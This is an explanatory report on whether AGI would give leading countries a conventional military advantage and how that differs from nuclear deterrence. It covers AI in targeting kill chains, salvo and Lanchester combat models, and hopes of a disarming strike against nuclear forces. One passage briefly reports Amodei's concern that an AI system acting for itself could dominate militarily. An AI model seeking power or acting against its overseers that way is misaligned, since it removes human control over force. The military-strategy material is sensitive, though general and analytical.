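# Whether AGI would give leading countries a conventional military advantage, and how that differs from nuclear deterrence

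## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Since 2024, several AI developers and security analysts have argued that a country with far better artificial intelligence than its rivals would beat them in war. An army has an advantage when it sees its enemy first, hits what it aims at, and decides faster than the enemy can respond. AI that could sift every satellite image and radio intercept, steer missiles and drones to their targets, and plan the next attack while the other side was still reading reports of the last one would give a country all three advantages. It might also design better weapons and run the factories that build them. The resulting military lead might be so large that fighting back would make no sense.

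A country with nuclear weapons can lose every tank it owns and still destroy its opponent's cities, so a conventional advantage may be much less useful against it than against a country without them. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI would weaken nuclear deterrence too.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people. Writers on strategy often blur the two, sometimes deliberately. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from present-day machine learning to superintelligence, because people have based revolutionary military claims on all of it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers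 the term "powerful AI", which he defines in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for a decisive military advantage is clearest for superintelligence. But they say a state with AGI might benefit mainly by spreading the technology through its economy, and other states could probably keep pace if it spread as gradually as the machines of the Industrial Revolution did.

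Conventional forces are armed forces and weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones. A state has conventional superiority if it can defeat an opponent's conventional forces with acceptable losses. Scouting means finding, identifying and tracking enemy forces well enough to attack them. Precision strike means hitting a chosen target with a guided weapon, so that each target takes few shots. Both are part of the kill chain, the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result. For example, a drone spots a radar, an analyst confirms what it is, a commander assigns a missile, the missile hits the radar, and a second drone photographs the damage. Most of the military hopes for AI concern some step in that chain.

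Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail. For example, an invasion fleet may stay in port if the coast it would attack has enough anti-ship missiles. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs any gain, even if the attack succeeds. Nuclear deterrence works mostly by punishment, and it depends on a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. When two rivals both have such forces, each can destroy the other no matter who shoots first, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction. Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities, and a perfect one would leave the opponent with nothing to retaliate with.

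### The main statements

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest version of the claim. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he writes that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than their best human counterparts, would work on weapons day and night and make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

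Aschenbrenner illustrates the value of such a lead with the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, in prepared defences, and by his account the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. He counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 lost coalition tanks against more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He says the coalition's technology, which included guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, was only 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's.

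Aschenbrenner leaves the reader to do the arithmetic that connects Kuwait to AI. If a century of progress takes a decade, each calendar year is worth ten ordinary years of weapons development, and a country two or three years behind is 20 to 30 years behind in technology, as Iraq was. That is how he can say that a lead of "a year or two or three" might be as decisive as the coalition's. But the result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If AI merely doubled the pace of progress, a three-year delay would put the follower about six years behind, a much smaller gap than Iraq's. The rate must also hold for getting weapons to troops, not just designing them. Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow things down. He also makes a second argument, about quantity. Once robots do the work, he thinks, the leader's economy could grow by tens of percent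 a year, and its factories could produce missile interceptors by the million and drones by the billion.

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) starts from a similar expectation and urges a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman quote that phrase as evidence of where the race is heading. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes more of the passage. Amodei writes that democracies should be strong enough not to be "undermined, conquered, or sabotaged by autocracies", and that they might make their lead durable, which he calls an "eternal 1991".

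Amodei's "eternal 1991" refers to the year the Cold War ended with the democracies on top. Russia kept thousands of warheads after the Soviet Union collapsed, so the United States never had a safe way to invade it, despite American superiority in everything else. Taken literally, an eternal 1991 is a world in which one side has overwhelming conventional strength but its rivals still have nuclear weapons. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the programme is against American security interests, whatever it is called. He reports that Amodei and the research organisation RAND call it the "entente", while others privately say "hegemony" or "crush China".

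In his later, darker essay, Amodei writes that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good shot at dominating the world militarily through superior weapons, cyber operations, influence operations or manufacturing. He worries both about an AI system acting for itself and about a dictator or company controlling one. His company, Anthropic, also warns in *2028 AI leadership* of regimes that treat AI as an instrument of military advantage over democracies.

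Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND are more guarded. Their February 2025 paper lists five national security problems that AGI might pose, and Mitre presented the list to a US Senate subcommittee the following month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025). Two of the five concern the balance of power between states. AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", a sudden invention that gives its first owner a decisive edge. Mitre's example is a program so good at finding holes in enemy networks that it achieves a "splendid first cyber strike", which completely disables the victim's ability to retaliate with a cyber attack. He does not say that it would also prevent retaliation with missiles.

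The other possibility is what Mitre and Predd call a systemic shift, in which many militaries obtain AGI and it changes how they all compete, without any single device being decisive. It might change whether hiding is easier than finding, whether a few accurate weapons beat many crude ones, and whether centralized command works better than decentralized command. The advantage would then go to whoever adopts the technology best, and Mitre cites the history of military innovation as evidence that adoption matters more than being first to a breakthrough. A country could therefore invent AGI and still be worse off for it. Even so, in a recorded statement that accompanies the testimony, Mitre advises the government to look for potential pathways to a wonder weapon and to get the technology to the people who would use it.

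*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that speed of decision may matter more than new weapons. An OpenAI paper, summarised in SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), argues that over the long run, economic strength and a lead in general-purpose technology have done more than any particular weapon to determine which states dominate. The OpenAI paper also notes that private spending on AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. On this view, a government's advantage would come from an industry whose timetable and priorities it does not control.

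A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* questions two assumptions in this premise, that AGI will arrive all at once with a jump in capability and that a technical breakthrough is the same as government adoption. If AI instead keeps improving gradually, there may never be a moment when one side has a decisive capability and the other lacks it. Chinese officers are having a similar debate. *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, reports in its reflections on warfare brought by AGI that many people regard large AI models only as enabling technologies, useful for improving existing weapons.

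### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

People who say that AI brings military dominance can mean different things. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) provides the most useful terms for distinguishing them. Subnuclear dominance would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. A strategic monopoly would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the monopolist's will.

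Their examples of subnuclear weapons are a cyberweapon that suddenly and comprehensively destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that ruins electronics), and next-generation drones. Any of these would leave the victim in a terrible position, but with its missiles intact. The examples that point towards monopoly all target the missiles or the people who would fire them. Sensors might make the ocean "transparent" and reveal nuclear submarines. AI might pinpoint the vehicles that carry mobile launchers. A "fog of war machine" could generate deceptions so elaborate that leaders no longer knew what was happening, and an anti-missile system could stop any missiles the victim still launched.

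The two tiers use much of the same technology. A network of sensors that can follow a column of tanks can also look for a missile launcher on a lorry. But the technology has to work better against nuclear forces, because destroying nine in ten of an enemy's tanks is a great victory, while a country that destroys nine in ten of its enemy's nuclear missiles could still lose several cities.

### How one becomes the other

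An argument that AGI would give a country a conventional military advantage is easily mistaken for an argument that it would also overcome nuclear deterrence. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* lists, among typical proposals for wonder weapons, an AGI that makes "the battlefield (or the location of the adversary's nuclear arsenal)" fully transparent, as though the second were a variant of the first. Amadori and colleagues, describing what they call the dominance doctrine, list drone swarms and automated industry alongside defences that undermine mutual assured destruction, all as routes to one "decisive strategic advantage" that neutralises any opponent cheaply.

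Even careful writers like Katzke and Futerman treat different claims about military advantage as much the same. They say that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it undermined nuclear deterrents. But they then cite Amodei's call for robust military superiority alongside Aschenbrenner's forecast of complete dominance. Superiority like that of the United States in 1991 does not meet their condition.

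Right after the Gulf War comparison, Aschenbrenner explicitly claims that the advantage would probably be great enough to take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent preemptively. He argues that sensors could locate the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces from behind enemy lines, and thousands of interceptors could target each incoming missile. His evidence for this is much weaker than his evidence for conventional victory, which comes from a real war with casualty figures. Nobody has built the devices he describes, and the Gulf War doesn't support his claim about a disarming strike because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to find.

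In a formal model the same step can disappear into an assumption. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race to AGI. In the standoff, a first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize worth V. It fails with probability 1 − π, in which case the attacker suffers damage D, and there is a cost I either way. The attacker breaks even when

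πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If success and failure are equally likely and I is negligible, V* equals D, so the prize must be worth as much as the destruction the attacker risks. Raising D therefore raises the threshold, which is how deterrence by punishment works. In the race to AGI, the threshold does not depend on D. The model assumes that the first state to obtain AGI dominates the second in every domain, so the first faces no threat of a second strike, and holding back does not make catastrophe less likely. The algebra is correct, but it does not establish that a country that had lost the race would be unable to fire missiles from submarines still at sea. If it could fire them, the equation would again need a term for retaliation.

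The claim raises three separate questions. Would better AI give a conventional advantage at all, once the other side hides, copies the technology or builds more weapons? Would the advantage win wars against states without nuclear weapons? Would it win wars against states that have them? Fearon thinks early users of AI on the battlefield might take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, or marginal territory from a nuclear one, but he denies that AGI would do much to help anyone seize large amounts of land from a nuclear-armed state. Aschenbrenner expects the country with better AI to win in every case, but he expects it to beat a nuclear power only by destroying that power's deterrent first.

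## How would better scouting and precision strike win battles?

An army that scouts and shoots better than its enemy wins by completing the kill chain sooner and more often. The chain has six steps: detecting a target, identifying it, tracking it, deciding what to do about it, striking it, and assessing the result. AI can help with all six, though not equally, and the United States already uses it for most of them. The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, targeting software that Palantir built for the Pentagon and American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran.

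### The kill chain step by step

Detection is limited largely by how much imagery people can examine. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a 2022 estimate from an executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite imaging company. He or she estimated that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's pictures. Image-recognition software can first mark anything that looks like a vehicle, ship or launcher, so that people look only at the marked places.

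Identification means working out what the marked object is, and merging data from different sources improves it. A satellite photograph might show a large vehicle under some trees, radio intercepts might place a missile unit in the same valley, and a drone might record the outline of a launch tube. Suppose one in ten such vehicles is a launcher, and each clue is five times as likely to come from a launcher as from an ordinary lorry. One clue raises the probability that the vehicle is a launcher to about 36 percent, two raise it to about 74 percent, and three to about 93 percent. This calculation assumes the clues are independent, which they are not if the enemy has staged all three.

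Merging data from different sources used to be slow. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the Maven project, says analysts once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. By 2024 Maven was combining 179 data sources on one map for the American command in the Middle East. But software can also misidentify things quickly. An essay on AI and military revolutions from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns that these systems can fail outside the conditions they were trained for and that an enemy can manipulate them. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the US military maintains that commanders always make the final call. But Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told the outlet that the process behind those calls now moves so fast that it is getting harder to cross-check.

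Tracking matters because many of the most valuable targets move. Suppose a missile launcher drives off at 30 kilometres an hour just after a satellite passes over. Ten minutes later it could be anywhere within five kilometres, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After an hour the area is about 2,800 square kilometres. Roads and rivers narrow the search in practice, but the area grows with the square of the delay, so a small saving in time can make a large difference. AI could pass the target from one sensor to the next as each loses sight of it, and predict the launcher's next move from its earlier ones. A former technology chief of the Maven programme says language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time.

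The decision covers which targets matter most, which weapon to use on each, and whether to fire at all. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a Maven user selects a target and compares the available aircraft and missile batteries by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm ranks the options, and the user orders the attack from the same screen. There are more than 3.6 million ways to assign ten weapons to ten targets, but algorithms much older than modern AI can find a good assignment almost instantly if the data are all in one place. The data were usually scattered, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer says that staff used to do this work across eight or nine systems and moved the detections between them by hand.

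The most quoted evidence for Maven's value comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. In exercises, about 20 people using the software matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It is less clear how much the software would help in battle, because this evidence compares an exercise with a war and doesn't measure enemy losses.

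Guided weapons have been accurate since the later years of the Vietnam War, so AI may add less to the strike itself. Its main contribution is to keep a weapon on course after the enemy has jammed its radio link. Most of the drones in Ukraine in 2024 could not work without a connection to a remote pilot. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a talk he gave that September, Paul Scharre describes a test he watched there in which the pilot locked onto a target and took his hands off the controls, and the drone flew itself the rest of the way. The software only had to keep a patch of pixels in the centre of the picture. Scharre calls the developer "essentially a guy in his garage", which suggests that the leading AI powers won't have this advantage to themselves. Building a drone that finds its own target is harder, because the drone has to identify the target on board.

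After a strike, commanders need to assess whether it worked. Otherwise they may waste a second missile on a wreck or leave a working launcher alone. Software can compare pictures from before and after the strike, and Maven's users can watch the target through the same sensors that found it. The result then goes back to the start of the chain, where the target is either removed from the list or marked to be hit again.

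### Why the slowest step sets the limit

AI can shorten the time it takes to hit one target and raise the number of targets an army hits in a day. Both gains stop growing when some other step becomes the bottleneck.

Suppose a missile strike takes two hours, with 60 minutes to identify the target, 30 to decide whether to fire, 20 for the missile's flight and 10 for everything else. If AI makes the identification and the decision instantaneous, the total falls to half an hour. Better analysis can't shorten it much further, because most of the remaining time is the missile's flight.

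The number of targets a force can strike in a day depends on whichever step can handle the fewest. A headquarters that can process 5,000 targets a day but has weapons and crews for only 500 strikes will strike 500. Something like this may have happened in Iran. According to Manson's figures, reported by GZERO Media, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. But three weeks in, the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate cited by Al-Monitor (2026). If these figures are right, the software could process at least ten times as many targets as the forces were striking. The forces may have been short of munitions, aircraft or targets worth hitting,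 or the lower rate may have been a political choice.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) argue in *Beyond Targeting* that the next bottlenecks in the American system are ammunition resupply and air strike planning. Artillery units that find targets faster will run out of ammunition faster, and resupplying them takes a great deal of planning that AI has not yet sped up. American commanders still plan air strikes on a decades-old 72-hour cycle. *Beyond Targeting* suggests that software could shorten both processes, but collecting the data it needs would be harder than writing it. Much of that data is held by individual units, in slides and in spreadsheets that each unit has designed for itself.

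An AGI could presumably read spreadsheets, and it might also write software and draft flying schedules. But it couldn't replace used munitions unless it also ran the factories that make them, so Aschenbrenner's argument about robots and industrial output matters here at least as much as his argument about automated research.

Another way to deal with a slow or broken step is to have a substitute for it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *AI and Warfare* describes the usual process as a series in which data passes from a sensor through several people to whoever can shoot. The commission expected AI to automate some of the middle stages and eventually turn the chain into something like a web. If three drones can each pass a target to any of four batteries, there are twelve routes from detection to strike, and losing one drone doesn't end the attack. But all twelve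 routes may depend on the same software and communications network, and an enemy who can disable those could block every route without attacking the drones.

### From the reconnaissance-strike complex to AI

Soviet officers had described most of these ideas about scouting and precision strike by the 1980s. Soviet plans for a war against NATO relied on superior numbers and on sending forces forward in successive waves. In the 1970s the United States began work on Assault Breaker, a project to find the later waves far behind the front and destroy them with guided weapons. Although the Americans built the hardware, Soviet officers did more to work out how it would change war.

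They called the combination a reconnaissance-strike complex. Vego (1990), in *Recce-Strike Complexes in Soviet Theory and Practice*, describes it as an automated system with four parts: reconnaissance, a mobile control centre, high-precision weapons (missiles and aircraft), and a way to determine the system's own position exactly. A version that used artillery was called a reconnaissance-fire complex. Commanders would assemble either kind for a particular task rather than keep it as a permanent unit, and one sensor might serve two complexes at once.

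The complex was meant to save time. Under the older method, scouts located a target once before the planning and again just before the strike, and tank units could move in the meantime. The complex would make the second look unnecessary. Soviet planners wanted to destroy a target within six to ten minutes of identifying it, and in good conditions artillery shells might land within two. Vego thought the Soviet versions probably lagged behind the American ones because Soviet command systems were poorly automated. He also writes that one of the Soviets' main concerns was to destroy NATO's nuclear delivery systems in Europe before NATO could use them. So even in the 1980s, some targets of "conventional" scouting and strike were nuclear.

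Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, made the best-known statement of the idea in 1984. *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, quotes his prediction that the new technology would make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive, which would bring them closer in effectiveness to weapons of mass destruction. Russian writers concluded that a defender who waited to be attacked would find it increasingly hard to win, and that defence might therefore have to begin with a pre-emptive strike.

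Andrew Marshall had followed the Soviet debate since the 1970s as head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares the long-term military prospects of the United States and its rivals. His office first thought that if these systems worried the Soviets so much, further American investment would worry them more. Around the time of the Gulf War, he assigned a staff member, Krepinevich, to judge whether the Soviets were right. *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002), completed in 1992, concluded that they probably were. The Pentagon soon replaced the Soviet-sounding title with "revolution in military affairs", mainly because people kept assuming that the revolution was only about technology.

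Krepinevich argues that to benefit from new technology, an army has to build it into working systems, find new ways of fighting with them, and reorganise itself accordingly. In one of his historical cases, Germany worked out mechanised warfare before its enemies did and dominated land combat from 1939 to 1942. In another, the American and Japanese navies both saw what aircraft carriers could do, and neither gained that kind of dominance, although war at sea changed just as much. A new way of fighting gives one side a large advantage only while the other side hasn't adopted or countered it.

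Krepinevich regarded the Gulf War as an early glimpse of the revolution. The coalition took almost six months to join its systems together, and even then achieved only a fraction of their potential. It had trouble finding Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and its methods of assessing damage had barely improved in decades. Iraq also neglected simple measures that would have made the coalition's job harder. The war is therefore a less straightforward precedent than Aschenbrenner suggests, because Iraq made the coalition's technology look better by giving it half a year to prepare.

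Krepinevich wrote that the key breakthrough would come when the networks that find targets and check damage were joined to the networks of weapons. AI is supposed to complete that step. The Pentagon now calls this goal Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, and Maven has become central to it. The work is unfinished. CSIS notes that in April 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the effort and wasn't tracking progress towards concrete goals.

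CSET judged in its essay that AI was unlikely to transform warfare in the near term, partly because neither the United States nor China had reorganised its forces around it. Its description of the technology as immature now looks dated, since every American combatant command had Maven licences by early 2026. Its point about organisation has held up better, because an air force that processes targets in seconds but schedules its flights three days ahead has the technology but hasn't reorganised around it.

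### The salvo model

The simplest account of how a faster kill chain might win battles is the salvo model of Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School. He introduced it in a 1986 book, gave the fullest version in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992), and published a journal version, *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (Hughes, 1995). Wills (2022) calls the model's equations a standard way of understanding cruise missile combat.

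Battleships wore each other down with gunfire over hours. A modern warship can fire enough missiles in one burst, or salvo, to disable several ships like itself, so the first exchange may settle the battle. If fleets A and B fire at each other simultaneously, their losses are

ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

ΔA = (βB − a₃A) / a₁

where

- A and B are the numbers of ships in each fleet;
- α and β are the numbers of accurate missiles that each ship of A and each ship of B fires;
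- a₃ and b₃ are the numbers of incoming missiles that each ship of A and each ship of B can stop;
- a₁ and b₁ are the numbers of hits needed to disable one ship of A and one ship of B;
- ΔA and ΔB are the numbers of ships that each fleet loses.

The number of ships a fleet loses equals the accurate shots fired at it minus the shots it stops, all divided by the hits needed to disable one ship. A negative result counts as zero, and a fleet can't lose more ships than it has. "Lose" here means put out of action, since sinking a ship may take two to four times as many hits.

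Scouting is a multiplier, σ (sigma), which runs from 0 for a fleet that can target nothing to 1 for a fleet that can target everything. A then fires σ<sub>A</sub>αA accurate missiles, and B fires σ<sub>B</sub>βB.

In a simple example, two opposing fleets have ten ships each. Each ship fires four accurate missiles, can stop three incoming ones, and is out of action after one hit. If both fleets can locate every enemy ship, each fires 40 missiles and stops 30. The ten that get through on each side put all the ships in both fleets out of action.

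Now suppose that B can target only half its missiles, but the fleets are otherwise identical. B fires 20 useful shots at A's fleet, which can stop 30, so A loses no ships. A still fires 40, and B loses all ten of its ships.

But a small improvement in B's defenses would undo this result. If each of B's ships can stop four missiles instead of three, B stops all 40 and loses no ships, rather than its whole fleet. B still scouts poorly and can't hurt A, so the battle is a draw.

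| B's scouting (σ<sub>B</sub>) | Missiles each B ship stops | A's losses | B's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The intermediate rows show why a modest scouting edge can be so valuable. A's defences stop the first 30 missiles however good B's scouting is, so only the last ten do any damage. If B's scouting falls by a tenth, B disables four fewer ships, and if it falls by a quarter, B disables none. This is the best formal support for the idea that better AI would bring lopsided victories, since a small improvement in finding targets can turn mutual destruction into a clean win.

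The same subtraction makes the victory fragile. Another interceptor, a few extra ships or some convincing decoys would reverse it if they moved the number of shots back across the threshold. If B's ships could take two hits each, five would survive the salvo. B might also do better by concentrating its missiles on fewer ships. Hughes assumes that each side spreads its missiles evenly over the enemy fleet, but he admits that this isn't always best. If A's ships can each defend only themselves, B can aim its 20 missiles at five of them, four at each, and disable all five.

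Scouting also determines who fires first. If A finds B and its missiles land before B can launch, B loses ten ships and A none, even if B's scouting would have been perfect a few minutes later. Hughes illustrates this with the aircraft carriers of 1942, when one carrier's planes could typically disable one enemy carrier. If three carriers fight two and attack first, they disable both and lose none. If the two attack first, they disable two of the three, and the remaining carrier faces two opponents. If both sides attack at once, the larger side loses two of its three carriers. Had the two sides worn each other down gradually with gunfire, it would have lost the equivalent of about three-quarters of one.

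Hughes calls such situations unstable, because the stronger side can no longer count on winning. The instability grows as fleets' striking power increases faster than their ability to survive hits. Two fleets that can each destroy the other by shooting first have a reason to shoot early, and the one with slightly worse sensors may have the stronger reason. The Russian writers made a similar point about pre-emption, and it weakens the hope that superior AI would make wars safe for the country that has it. Naval writers still use the equations to study this problem. CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations*, for example, considers what happens when a fleet spreads out and what it means to fire effectively first.

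The number of ships was the only attribute Hughes found consistently valuable, and he doesn't claim that scouting always matters most. If A has twice as many ships, each of B's ships needs twice the firepower, twice the defences and twice the resistance to damage for B to match A. One of his students varied the other factors to see whether scouting generally matters more than, say, alertness in defence, and found that the answer depended on the particular fleets. The ten-ship example is dramatic partly because it puts both sides near the threshold.

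### What the model leaves out

Another student tested this family of models against 14 naval battles of the two world wars and found that they reproduced the battles fairly well. But he had to put in what had happened, including which ships fired, for how long and how accurately. Without that information the models predict nothing, and Hughes says more detailed simulations are no better. So nobody can use the salvo equations to forecast how AI would affect a war over, say, Taiwan, because nobody knows each side's σ beforehand.

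A third student compared the equations with 275 battles in a computer wargame. One of the main discrepancies was that ships fired at targets that others had already dealt with. AI should help with this by improving data sharing, a more mundane benefit than those that usually attract attention.

The model fits land warfare much less well. A soldier in a trench or a cellar has protection that a ship at sea doesn't. Fire on land also works by forcing the enemy to take cover, and an army can capture a position without killing many of its defenders. Fire that misses occasionally matters at sea too. In the model's equations, the German torpedo boats' attack at Jutland in 1916 would have no effect because every torpedo missed, but the British battleships turned away from it and the German fleet escaped.

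They also describe a single salvo between two fleets that have no reserves and no need to save ammunition. Suppose each ship in the example carries only four missiles. A destroys B's half-blind fleet without a loss, but its ten ships have no missiles left. If B has ten more ships in port, and has repaired its scouting by the time they arrive, they fire 40 missiles. A can stop at most 30, so it loses its whole fleet and can't shoot back. Because it had no reloads, A loses the war at sea despite winning the first battle.

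Both sides also learn during a long war. After its first defeat, B might fit the fourth interceptor or jam A's sensors, and A would then have to find a way around that. A's scouting edge will keep winning battles only if A adapts faster than B does.

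## Could the weaker side hide, deceive or outnumber?

A fleet with poor scouting can still avoid defeat if it has enough ships, interceptors or decoys. Armies and air forces have similar options, but these might not work against an opponent with far better AI. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., RAND, 2026) examines this problem by dividing warfare into four contests. It asks whether many cheap weapons beat a few excellent ones, whether forces can stay hidden from an enemy searching for them, how much headquarters should leave to local units, and whether attackers or defenders have the upper hand in computer networks.

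The RAND researchers assume that AI has removed human intelligence as a limit, so a military can have as much analysis and planning as it wants, and they ask what would still hold it back. They also assume that the opponents are peers, which would presumably have good AI of their own. The findings therefore apply best when both sides have the technology or when one has only a short lead, and are less useful for judging what a country several years ahead could do.

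Burdette and the others advise the American military to use AI in ways that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". A country with worse AI could follow much of the same advice.

### Outnumbering a better force

For decades the Pentagon has bought small numbers of excellent, expensive weapons, such as the F-35 fighter, which costs about $80 million. Researchers at RAND think AI favours larger numbers of cheaper ones. Cheap attack drones can now be as accurate as expensive cruise missiles, and no pilot dies when one is lost. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the researchers' main illustration, in which 300 superb autonomous fighters lose to 950 simpler drones despite a nine-to-one advantage in quality.

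The result comes from equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Let J be the number of jets and D the number of drones. Each jet shoots down α drones a minute, and each drone shoots down β jets a minute. Then

dJ/dt = −βD

dD/dt = −αJ

Multiplying the first equation by αJ and the second by βD makes their right-hand sides identical. The quantity αJ² − βD² therefore stays constant throughout the battle. The jets win if it is positive, and the drones win if it is negative.

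Under Lanchester's square law, doubling a side's kill rate doubles its strength, but doubling its numbers quadruples it, because the extra aircraft add firepower and give the enemy more targets. According to the U.S. Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a force twice as large used to be twice as powerful, until machine guns and modern artillery made it four times as deadly.

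If each jet kills nine times as fast as each drone, 300 jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and 950 drones have a strength of 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 304 left, which is the square root of the difference. The break-even point is 900 drones, three times the number of jets.

This calculation works only if the nine is a ratio of kill rates. ScienceBlog describes it as a ratio of losses, with each jet killing nine enemy aircraft for every one lost. At that exchange rate, the 950 drones would destroy only about 106 jets before they ran out, and the jets would win. But the RAND authors' historical example makes sense only with kill rates. Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, and they calculate that three times as many Mustangs (the square root of nine) would have been enough to beat it. In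 the battle between jets and drones, 300 jets and about 646 drones are lost, or only a little over two drones per jet.

The Me 262's advantage in quality is also a rough upper limit, since the RAND researchers doubt that anyone could get a much larger one over a sophisticated peer. But a country far ahead in AI might not be fighting a peer. If its aircraft killed a hundred times as fast as the enemy's, the enemy would need ten times as many to match them.

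ScienceBlog says the cheaper swarm wins "every time", but small changes to the example reverse the result.

| Change to the battle | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| None: 950 drones fight 300 jets at once | Drones | 304 |
| The jets shoot down 100 drones before the rest can fire | Jets | 99 |
| Each jet kills 11 times as fast as a drone | Jets | 89 |
| The drones arrive in two groups of 475 | Jets | 200 |
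| The aircraft fight a series of one-on-one duels | Jets | 194 |

Better scouting could produce the second and fourth cases, because the jets would see the drones first and could attack one group before the other arrived. So a country can't count on numbers to make up for bad scouting unless it can also get its aircraft to the same place at the same time.

The last case is the biggest problem for the RAND example. In a series of duels, extra aircraft wait their turn, so strength grows in proportion to numbers rather than to their square. Losses in the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war and the Korean War do not fit the square law, and massing aircraft brought no general advantage in those campaigns. Networked drones might come closer to Lanchester's assumptions than human pilots did, since many could fire at one target from a distance, but nobody has fought a large battle between such forces.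 The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, has long complained that models of war rest on a "base of sand" because people know so little about how combat works.

Which law applies also determines whether outnumbering the stronger side saves money. The RAND paper estimates that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20. If each of the 300 superior jets costs as much as a J-20, then 950 Valkyries would cost about as much as 202 of those jets, or a third less than the whole fleet. But if air combat is mostly duels, the weaker side would need more than 2,700 drones to win, which would cost as much as about 575 J-20s.

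Some of the savings are real whichever law applies. A robotic aircraft needs no pilot training and can sit in storage for years like a missile. But a War on the Rocks article on the American programme to build uncrewed combat aircraft points out that most of a fighter's cost has nothing to do with its cockpit. A robot with the same sensors, engine and weapons as a crewed fighter would still be expensive, so most of the saving has to come from building a less capable aircraft. The RAND paper warns the Pentagon against adding expensive features to every drone, because that would leave it with a small force again.

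In Ukraine, cheap, commercially derived drones have already given both armies more aircraft than they could otherwise afford. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that military drones, crewed aircraft or artillery could have done all the same jobs. The cheap drones mattered because both armies could stockpile so many.

Iran had some success with the same approach in 2026, when large numbers of missiles and drones let it keep inflicting losses without control of the air. According to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), the United States dominated the skies and carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. It destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven American service members.

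A country that leads in AI could also choose to field large numbers of weapons. If Aschenbrenner is right that robots would run its factories, it could eventually build more drones than its rivals, as well as better ones. Numbers help the weaker side only while the leader relies on small, expensive forces or its factories are no more productive than anyone else's.

### Hiding from a better finder

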